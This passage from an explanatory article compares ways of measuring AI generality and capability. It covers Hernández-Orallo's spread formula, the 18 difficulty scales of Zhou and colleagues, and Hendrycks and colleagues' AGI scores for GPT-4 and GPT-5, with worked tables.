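The formula for spread compares the agent with an ideal one that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it. The ideal agent has M = Ψ²/2, the smallest value possible for that capability, so its spread is zero. Any other agent with the same capability has some successes at difficulties above Ψ, which makes M larger and the spread greater than zero. The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

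Three hypothetical agents illustrate this on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. Easy-first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Half-everywhere solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Hard-only solves every task above difficulty 5 and no others.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | M | 2M − Ψ² | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-first | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |
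| Half-everywhere | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Hard-only | 5 | 37.5 | 50 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

If the tasks are spread evenly over the scale, all three agents also have the same average score, 50%. Only the spread separates them.

It matters whether an agent's successes are on easy or hard tasks. An earlier formula by Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added up the variance of an agent's scores within each level of difficulty and took the reciprocal. Easy-first and Hard-only each solve either everything or nothing at a given level, so their variance is zero and both would be infinitely general. The 2021 formula distinguishes them because M is three times as large for Hard-only.

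Real curves usually slope. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a report that introduced the same formulas, proves that if a curve falls according to a normal distribution, its spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. A person with capability 10 and spread 2 would then solve about 84% of tasks at difficulty 8, half at 10 and 16% at 12. With a spread of 0.5, the same person would solve nearly all tasks at 8 and almost none at 12.

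This makes highly general agents predictable. Once a perfectly general agent has solved one task, a tester knows it can solve every easier one. If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. An agent can also become more capable without losing generality. If its whole curve moves 4 units to the right, with perfect success on the newly added easy tasks, capability rises by 4 and spread stays the same.

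Because Γ can be infinite and its size depends on the difficulty scale, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalized score, γ. It runs from +1 for an agent like Easy-first, through 0 for one like Half-everywhere, to −1 for one like Hard-only. If q is the greatest difficulty on the scale, a flat curve has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ), and the least general curve has twice that. The normalized score compares the agent's S² with these two values:

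γ = −(S² − S²_flat) / (S²_max − S²_flat)

The copy of the paper in the US National Library of Medicine's archive has a square root over the whole fraction. This can't be right, because for Easy-first the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −1, which has no real square root. The same is true for every agent more general than a flat curve. Without the root, as above, the three agents score exactly +1, 0 and −1. Taking the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restoring its sign would give the same three scores but different values in between. A reader can therefore tell from a published score of 0.31 that an agent does better on easy tasks, but not exactly how large its spread is.

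### Why limited resources favor easy tasks

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that if harder tasks take more brain tissue, energy or computation, generality is the way to reach a given capability with the fewest resources. They do not assume that generality is good for its own sake. In a worked example from Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report, the effort a task takes is proportional to its difficulty, and an agent already solves every task up to difficulty 10. Learning every task between 10 and 11 would take 10.5 units of effort and add 1 to the agent's capability. Learning one task in ten between 10 and 17.6 would take the same effort but add only 0.76.

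The report also simulates selection. Among 200 agents with random results on 200 tasks, capability and generality had a correlation of −0.01. After selection removed agents that fell below a minimum capability or exceeded a maximum effort, the correlation among the survivors rose to 0.62. Evolution or engineering could therefore make the two properties correlate even though their formulas don't require it. Hernández-Orallo suggests this is one reason people confuse them.

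The argument depends on tasks of every difficulty being equally common and equally rewarded. If one hard problem is worth far more than the rest, as predicting protein shapes was for biologists, it may be better to build a specialized system.

### Experiments with people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to a wide range of existing results. The difficulty ratings come from the tasks themselves in the first six rows of the table, and from how well agents performed in the rest.

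| Test | Subjects | Source of the difficulty rating | Mean γ | Correlation of γ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 types of neural network | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odor memory | 10 rats | Number of scents | 0.28 | 0.16 |
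| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Disagreement among similar flowers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess, 2005 | 12 programs | Opponent's final score | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human | Comparison with the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human | Ranks | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| General video games | 23 AI systems | Ranks | 0.78 | 0.02 |
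| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranks | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |

(The table omits a 2015 chess championship. The paper's summary lists it with the same two values as the letter series, which contradicts the text's description of it as more general than the 2005 event. The row looks like a copying error.)

In the maze test, people traced a route through a lattice and tried to collect as many yellow dots as they could. The researchers rated the 23 mazes for difficulty, from 8.88 to 19.41, using features such as size, the density of dots and the number of steps. Most people did somewhat better on the easier mazes, but 13% had a score below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them used a strategy that suited only certain mazes, such as staying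 in the middle. A factor analysis of the same results found no dominant general factor, since no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation. Yet some individuals had very high generality, which a factor analysis of the group can't detect.

The low average of 0.31 is harder to interpret. The scale has no trivially easy mazes, so the left-hand end of the curves is unknown. With only 23 attempts per person, a few careless mistakes could also change a curve considerably. The notes to Hernández-Orallo's published code list 530 participants, 496 of them with demographic details, so the analysis seems to have left out the 34 people without them.

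The letter series gives the clearest case of high capability with low generality. The 35 problems asked for a missing or next letter, and the researchers rated each problem's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that solves it plus the logarithm of the number of steps that program takes. Two simple programs looked only for arithmetic progressions. They reached capabilities between 11 and 12 because some hard series follow that pattern, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed on easier series that follow a different one. Programs that gave the same letter every time mostly had low capability and low generality. Among the 48 people, γ averaged 0.45 and correlated with capability at 0.36, so the better solvers tended to be more consistent.

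For object recognition, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused data from Rajalingham and others. Subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but this comes from only eight points, one each for humans, macaques and six network designs. The researchers warn that the range of difficulties was small and that each point combines many results, with 1,472 people behind the human point and five monkeys behind the macaque one. They think the setup may have caused the correlation, since within a short range of difficulties a high score tends to go with a steep fall in performance at the end of the range.

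Generality also means something different for a group than for an individual, because a group can look less general than any of its members. If one person solves everything up to difficulty 4 and another everything up to 6, both are infinitely general, but their averaged curve falls in two steps, with a spread of 1 and a generality of 1.

The rats had to tell a new scent from one they had met before, while the number of scents to remember rose to 72. Psychologists often score this test as though a rat had a memory of fixed size that works perfectly until it is full. If so, a curve of success against the number of scents would have a single sharp drop. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves, so the number of scents barely predicted whether they would succeed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as evidence against a fixed memory capacity. It could equally mean that the number of scents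 is a poor measure of difficulty for rats. A low generality score can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on both the animal and the measure of difficulty.

The iris experiment used a classic data set of 150 flowers, which programs sort into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. It compared 419 classifiers from a public collection, after removing those with accuracy below 35%, which is close to what guessing would achieve. Under one way of rating difficulty, the most capable classifier was a neural network, with a capability of 0.80 and a spread of 0.19. The most general was a type of decision tree, with a capability of 0.53 and a spread of 0.11. The tree misclassified more flowers, but its errors were more consistently on the hard ones.

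Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude from the experiments that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. In one of their examples, however, Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, were more general than humans on a simple test of learning from rewards, although the two had similar capability.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor g, also found that test scores were less strongly correlated among more able people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. He compared this with diminishing returns in economics, suggesting that the more mental "energy" people already have, the less they gain from more. Later psychologists suggested that a weakness in some central process holds back everything a person does, whereas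 people without such a weakness can be good at some things and not others.

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, reviews the dispute over this finding, which many researchers have replicated. One objection is that able people find the questions too easy. If nearly everyone in a group gets full marks, there is little variation for a general factor to explain. In 1995 Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group. The effect disappeared, and the more able group had the higher correlations.

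If the law held for machines, better AI systems would tend to rely on a collection of special skills. Hernández-Orallo looked for this pattern in a 2015 video game competition and in an artificial world of simple programs, and did not find it in either. The data were also too limited to establish the opposite law, under which generality would rise with ability.

The 2021 experiments test a different version of the law, in which more capable individuals have lower normalized generality. The table gives little support for it. Only three of the 12 correlations are negative, and one of those is −0.01. The strongest negative correlation, −0.32 for the iris classifiers, changes to 0.11 with the other difficulty rating. Several correlations are too weak, or come from too few subjects, to show much either way. For example, the correlation of 0.16 for rats is based on only ten animals.

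These results don't refute Spearman's original finding, because his law concerns correlations across a group, while γ describes the shape of one individual's curve. Hernández-Orallo pointed out in a 2018 report that high generality can even produce Spearman's pattern. If everyone is highly general and the tests are too easy for the able group, its members will get nearly everything right, and the correlations between their scores will shrink. The 2021 paper is therefore best read as evidence that individuals need not become more specialized as they become more capable.

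Whether more able systems look more specialized can depend on the measure. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compared about 40 methods for playing Atari games and 23 entries in the video game competition. When they measured regularity by overall variance, its correlations with ability were −0.68 and −0.84, so the more able systems looked much less regular. When they used the steepness of the characteristic curve as a proxy for generality, the correlations with ability were only −0.16 and −0.03.

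### Dependence on the difficulty rating

All of these results depend on how the tester rates difficulty. Even a change that leaves every task in the same order can alter the scores. For example, if a tester squares each difficulty and divides by ten, the scale still runs from 0 to 10, but a task rated 5 is now rated 2.5.

| Agent | Capability, old scale | Capability, new scale | Spread, old scale | Spread, new scale |
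|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-first | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-everywhere | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard-only | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 6.12 |

Three agents that were equally capable on the original scale now differ in capability by a factor of three, and the one that can't do any easy tasks scores highest. Perfect generality stays the same, because a curve with one sharp drop still has one sharp drop however much the scale is stretched, but other levels of generality can change.

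Hernández-Orallo recognizes the problem and recommends scales whose units add up, so that a task of difficulty 6 is in some real sense twice as hard as one of difficulty 3. One candidate is the complexity of the shortest solution. This still depends on the programming language the tester uses, but changing the language alters the rating by at most a fixed amount. In Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, complexity is in an exponent, so a change of the same size can multiply an environment's weight by an enormous factor.

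Nobody can calculate such a complexity for most practical tasks. A tester can instead rate tasks by human success rates, features of the problem, the resources a solution needs or the results of other AI systems. Ratings based on other systems make the generality score relative again, because adding systems to the comparison could change an agent's score even if its answers stayed the same.

Some of these methods also make high generality likely from the start. For the table rows that use ranks or reference scores, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned each game or test into a series of pass marks, from low to high. An agent that clears a high mark on a game automatically clears the lower ones, so its curve for that game has a single sharp drop. This may partly explain why all four of those rows have averages of 0.74 or more, while the people in the maze test averaged 0.31. The high averages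 are therefore weak evidence that video game programs are more consistent than people.

### Generality as average performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that developers test for generality instead of intelligence. They compare language models and find that high scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, do not reliably coincide with human preference or good results on practical tasks. They also reject the assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that intelligence is a single real property behind a model's performance.

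They define generality as a model's expected performance over the tasks in its environment. To estimate it, a tester averages the model's scores on a varied sample of tasks. This requires no difficulty ratings, and the sample can include new tasks as people find new uses for AI. But Anna and Ben, the two students with the same average, would be equally general on this single scale. Dhar and colleagues prove that testing on n independent tasks reduces the error in the estimated average by a factor of about √n, which is a good reason to use many tasks.

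Their paper contains an argument against its own definition. It points out that a model that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest, and that an evaluation should distinguish them. For this purpose Dhar and colleagues adopt the characteristic curve and define generality a second time, as the reciprocal of spread. They attribute the idea to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula for spread is different:

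S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves.

This measures how far the successes lie from their own average, regardless of where that average is. The successes of Easy-first and Hard-only each span 5 units, so both agents get a spread of 3.23 and a generality of 0.31. The formula therefore fails to distinguish them, which is what Dhar and colleagues introduced it to do. Half-everywhere gets a generality of 0.15. An agent that solved every task from 0 to 10 would get a spread of 9.13 and a generality of 0.11, the lowest of the four, whereas the 2021 formula would give it infinite generality. Because the later version penalizes a model for solving more tasks, it could not measure progress.

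### Evenness and breadth

Most writing about AI, including the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), uses generality to mean breadth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead measure evenness across difficulty, within whatever set of tasks the tester has chosen. People can do far more kinds of task than the iris classifiers, which only sort three kinds of flower, but the classifiers' normalized generality averaged at least 0.75, far above the average for people solving mazes.

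A tester can make the measure reflect breadth by choosing tasks from many subjects and rating their difficulty on a common scale. An agent that cannot handle one subject will then fail some easy tasks, which lowers its generality. This is why the failures of the steady agent that missed every question from one domain showed up on the curve. But the method needs a way to compare the difficulty of a translation with that of a chess problem, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave a universal measure of difficulty to future research.

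Even with such a scale, the number does not show why an agent fell short. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 in nine subjects and nothing in the tenth, while another can handle tasks up to difficulty 5 in all ten subjects but makes a careless mistake on one task in ten. Both succeed on 90% of tasks up to difficulty 5 and on none beyond it, so both have a capability of 4.5, a spread of 1.5 and a generality of 0.67. Having the careless agent check its work could catch its mistakes, but checking would not help the other agent with the tenth subject.

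The 2018 report partly avoided this problem by counting a task as solved if the agent could be expected to succeed on it often enough, for example at least 70% of the time. Occasional slips did not matter, so the careless agent would have perfect generality, but the agent with the missing subject would not. The 2021 definition uses average results directly. This is easier when each test-taker attempts a task only once, but it mixes unreliability with specialization.

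Anna and Ben can also tie on this measure. If every subject has the same mix of easy and hard questions, Ben's six perfect scores and four zeros produce a flat curve at 60%. Anna's curve is identical if she gets 60% right at every level of difficulty. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, both then have a capability of 6 and a spread of 4.9. Anna would be perfectly general only if the questions she got right were the easiest 60%.

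A tester has to keep the results for each subject separate to find out which ones an agent neglects. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes a step in this direction by plotting characteristic curves for 15 language models on each of 18 kinds of demand that a task can make.

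## Ability profiles on fixed difficulty scales

To find the subjects in which a model is weak, a tester needs comparable scores across subjects. Average marks on existing tests are not comparable because they depend on each test's difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, posted March 2025; revised version in *Nature*, April 2026) sets out 18 difficulty scales that apply to both test questions and models. A model's levels on these scales make up its ability profile.

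Zhou and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to show how an average score depends on the mix of questions. The model correctly answered 62% of nearly 3,800 questions whose main difficulty was knowledge of the natural sciences. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%. Its ability on the natural science scale would stay at 4.3, because that depends on how often the model succeeds at each level of difficulty, not on the number of questions at each level.

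### From rubrics to a profile

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric that describes what a test question demands at each level from 0 to 5+, with three examples per level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

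The other two scales cover features that make an item harder without calling for more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely a similar item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. Volume reflects how long the item would take a competent person. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have a higher volume than one sum, but they need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess will be wrong.

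An item can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In the Sally–Anne test, the test-taker must realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. This item might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A given level should be equally difficult on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. In the formal definition in *Nature*, an item's level is the highest l for which at least 95% of samples of 10^l people include someone who answers correctly. "Highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", since a larger sample is more likely to include such a person.

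OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings on the 18 scales. Moros and colleagues had also rated the demands of test items in an earlier, smaller study, but without detailed rubrics or any scales for knowledge.

Fifteen language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered the items. For each model and scale, the researchers drew what they call a subject characteristic curve. It is like the curves in Hernández-Orallo's earlier work, but uses the demand on one scale instead of overall difficulty. To limit interference from other demands, they counted an item at a given level only if none of its other demands was higher. For example, they would leave an item at level 2 for logical reasoning out of the logical reasoning curve if it also needed level 5 medical knowledge.

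They fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the results and took the area under it as the model's ability. This area is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 answers about half of the items at level 4 and more of the easier ones.

### Predicting success on one item

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to predict whether a model will get a new item right. The simplest subtracts each of the item's demands from the model's matching ability and turns the difference, x, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives 50% when demand and ability are equal. It then averages the probabilities. One version uses the geometric mean, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average.

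The table applies this version to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, using three of the scales. The first item is a typical problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The second is a hypothetical problem with demands like those in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-style problems.

| Scale | Model's ability | Word problem: demand | Word problem: probability | Olympiad problem: demand | Olympiad problem: probability |
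|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 5 | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 4 | 57% |
| Learning and abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |
| Geometric mean | | | 96% | | 49% |

The model actually scores 90.5% on GSM8K, close to the prediction, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, far below it. One reason for the second error may be that an average lets strength on one scale make up for weakness on another, whereas a mistake in any part of a hard problem can make the answer wrong. Multiplying the three probabilities, which treats the scales as independent requirements, gives 88% and 12%. Two benchmarks and three scales are too few to show that multiplying is better in general.

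Comparing abilities with demands can also help explain failures. If the model's quantitative ability dropped from 4.5 to 3, the model would still solve most grade-school problems, but at 1 it would fail many of them.

### How accurate the predictions are

The main predictor in the *Nature* paper is a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. The researchers trained one forest for each language model, using the 19 ratings of each item and whether the model had answered it correctly. They measured a forest's accuracy by the chance that it ranks an item the language model got right above one the language model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

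The paper reports three tests of the predictor. In the first, the new items came from tasks that the predictor had seen in training. In the others, whole tasks or whole benchmarks were held out of training. The table also includes results from the paper's supplement for predictors with fewer ratings.

| Ratings the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
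| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped for the last row, so the table follows the order in the main results.)

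The probabilities predicted from the full set of ratings were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings with two predictors that work directly from the question text. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the purpose matched the ratings on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. A random forest using numerical summaries of the words scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones. Both lost much more accuracy on new benchmarks than the ratings did. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training a predictor on them took about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version.

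These results support rating several demands more strongly than they support the need for 18 separate abilities. Six ratings do almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks. The full set's advantage over a single difficulty rating also shrinks, from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks.

The random forest uses only the ratings of the items and the model's past results, not the ability profiles. The simple formula uses the profiles, but its best version scored 0.76 on familiar tasks, only slightly more than the single difficulty rating. The profiles are therefore more useful for describing where a model is weak than for predicting its answers.

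### What popular benchmarks measure

A benchmark's name may be a poor guide to what makes its items difficult. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks had a wide range of demands on the abilities it claims to test and low demands on the others. None passed both checks, and six had no scale with both a wide range of demands and a high enough average level.

| Benchmark | What it claims to test | Where its demands varied widely |
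|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Finding specific details in a text |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem-solving | Atypicality |

The thresholds for these checks are judgment calls. A benchmark that deliberately contains only very hard reasoning problems would fail the first check because its range is narrow, though it could still test that level well.

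The ratings help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. GSM8K requires little reasoning, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can reason. Developers often cite GPQA, a set of expert science questions, as a reasoning test, but it is difficult mainly because of the knowledge it requires. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, reported that reasoning models' performance collapses on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi as the number of disks grows. According to Zhou and colleagues, extra disks mostly increase the amount of work, not the level of reasoning required.

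Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* summarizes the study as showing that AI can reason, but only up to a point. That point differs between models, and the experiments included no model newer than early 2025.

The mismatch between the benchmarks' names and what they demand also affects measurements of breadth. If a tester counts how many of these benchmarks a model passes, a model with wide knowledge could get credit for logic, medical calculation and a sense of time. The tester could avoid this by choosing items according to their ratings.

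### Difficulty instead of percentiles

A system's ability on one of these scales depends on how difficult an item it can answer, whereas its row on DeepMind's grid depends on the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms. Its ability level does not change when people or other AI systems improve, so testers could compare models released years apart.

The units still depend on people, because the rule of thumb is based on how many people could answer an item. But an ability of 4 does not mean that a model is better than 99.9% of people. The one person in 1,000 who can answer a hard medical question is rarely the one who can answer a hard legal question, though both questions are on the applied sciences scale. A model at level 4 can answer about half of such questions in each field, so it may know more overall than any of those people.

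With 18 scores, generality depends on the shape of the profile. Anna would have an even profile and Ben a very uneven one, although their averages are the same. The shape does not show how capable a system is, because a profile can be just as even at level 1 as at level 5. Zhou and colleagues do not calculate a generality score, though they note that one could be calculated from a profile. To count the scales on which a model is good enough, a tester would still have to choose a pass mark.

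The 15 profiles differed in shape. Larger models scored higher, particularly on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, were stronger in logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Even a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters showed this pattern. However, the 2025 version warns that the result for understanding other minds depends on only about 300 items.

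### Relying on a language model's ratings

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the models tested. To check the ratings, five of the *General Scales* authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people assigned to each item. They discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86. The people's agreement with one another before discussion averaged 0.83.

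According to the supplement, ratings by DeepSeek-V3, another company's model, led to almost equally accurate predictions, so the results are unlikely to depend on peculiarities of GPT-4o. Still, the people who checked the ratings were not independent of the project, and some of the hardest items were outside their expertise. Their agreement with GPT-4o is least informative for these items, which matter most for rating a strong model.

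Some individual ratings by people and GPT-4o were far apart. For applied science, the people rated a question about the results of fertilization at level 0, perhaps because they considered biology a natural science, while GPT-4o rated it at level 4. Whenever the two ratings differed by two levels or more, GPT-4o's was higher.

### Choosing and separating the scales

Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 scales to cover abilities that are general and easy to understand, and they treated two abilities as distinct if many tasks could need a lot of one but not the other. They left out vision, robotics and navigation, and all the items are in English. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a secondary author of their paper, who admits to a likely bias in its favor, looks forward to scales for propensities, or what a system tends to do, which could help with safety testing.

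The way the list divides abilities affects how general a model looks. The list has 16 scales, excluding atypicality and volume, and five of them measure knowledge. A model that is weak only in knowledge is therefore weak on five scales, or 31%. The researchers also group the same 16 scales into eight broad abilities, and the same model is weak on only one of these, or 12.5%.

The scales are also less separate than they appear in the profiles. An item counts at level 4 on the logic curve if its other demands are no higher than 4, so it may also need level 4 knowledge. A model with strong reasoning but little knowledge would fail such items and get a lower logic score, which could make its abilities look more even than they are. Scores therefore depend partly on which items are in the test. Adding copies of the same items would not change a curve, but replacing them with purer logic problems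 could. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands occur together in their set of items.

### The top of the scale

The strongest models were close to the limits of the test. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, and there were few good items at level 5 or above. Some models have ability scores above 5, but these scores are extrapolations. To fit each curve, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success would fall to zero by level 20. Their description can be read as giving this assumption either half as much weight as all the measured levels combined or the same weight. Either way, the assumption strongly affects the estimate of where success falls to half for a model that still does well at level 5.

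Zhou and colleagues expect to add higher levels to their scales, which in principle have no upper limit. But the rule of thumb that makes the scales comparable reaches its limit around level 11, because about one person in ten billion could answer an item at that level and fewer than ten billion people are alive. AI has already solved some problems that no human had, as Genewein and colleagues reported. Counting the people who could solve such a problem doesn't give it a level, so the highest levels would need another measure of difficulty, such as the length of the shortest solution.

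## Two tests of AGI built on ten cognitive abilities

Google DeepMind's grid has no list of tasks, and the difficulty scales of Zhou and colleagues have no pass mark. Two other groups have tried to supply both, starting from what psychologists know about the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities and combines the results into a percentage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses ten somewhat different abilities and a broader group of people, and doesn't calculate a total. Burnell's group worked at Google DeepMind and included Morris, Legg and Dafoe, who had also worked on the grid.

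### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth). Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which they consider the best-supported model of human intelligence. The theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, the same method that produced the general factor. It arranges abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time have moved toward this model.

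Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities. They gave each domain ten points and divided these among narrower abilities. For example, one of the points for on-the-spot reasoning is for adaptation, which a tester can check with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work it out from feedback on each choice. A user might test long-term memory by asking a model to summarize the ending of a novel draft that it read the day before.

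The definition includes task descriptions and sample questions but no fixed exam. Anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. In an audit, Aguilera Briones gave the definition a high score for having a usable test. That score is fair compared with DeepMind's grid, but generous given how much the definition leaves to the grader.

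The standard is also higher than its name suggests. A score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, including calculus, musical judgment and fast reactions, so many people with university degrees would fall short. But Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialized job skills, so a single person could still meet the standard, whereas no one could meet the grid's Competent level if it were read strictly.

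### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
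| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Making up facts; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, using a mouse |
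| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, their worst result. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a model that can't keep what it learns starts every conversation from nothing.

Developers have found ways around this weakness. They can give a model a very long text, such as a company's entire code, so that working memory substitutes for long-term storage. They can also connect it to a search engine to make up for poor recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. In their view, a long text can't replace memory in work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

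Each domain is worth at most ten points. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved new theorems would score no higher. The total therefore measures breadth up to a fixed standard, but not performance above it. This makes it a poor guide to some dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out all AI research without people. Either system could still score zero on some of the tested abilities, such as rhythm.

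In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues also still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best current models would probably score above zero on at least one test where GPT-5 scored zero. The card-sorting task, which tests adaptation, resembles the games in ARC-AGI-3 because both have unstated rules, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on those games with a special test setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. But adaptation counts for only one point, and even full marks for the whole reasoning domain would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%.

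### Adding up the profile

The total puts the ten scores back on a single scale, so it has the same weakness as the average of Anna's and Ben's exams. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

A tester who still wants one number can use the geometric mean or the minimum score instead of the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. The last column of the table changes only GPT-5's memory storage score, from 0% to 30%.

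| Rule | Anna | Ben | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 60% | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The second and third rules separate Anna from Ben, which the average does not. But they give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, even though GPT-5 did better in seven domains and no worse in the other three. The change in memory storage also adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but 54 to the geometric mean.

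Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. These rules all belong to one family, the generalized means:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

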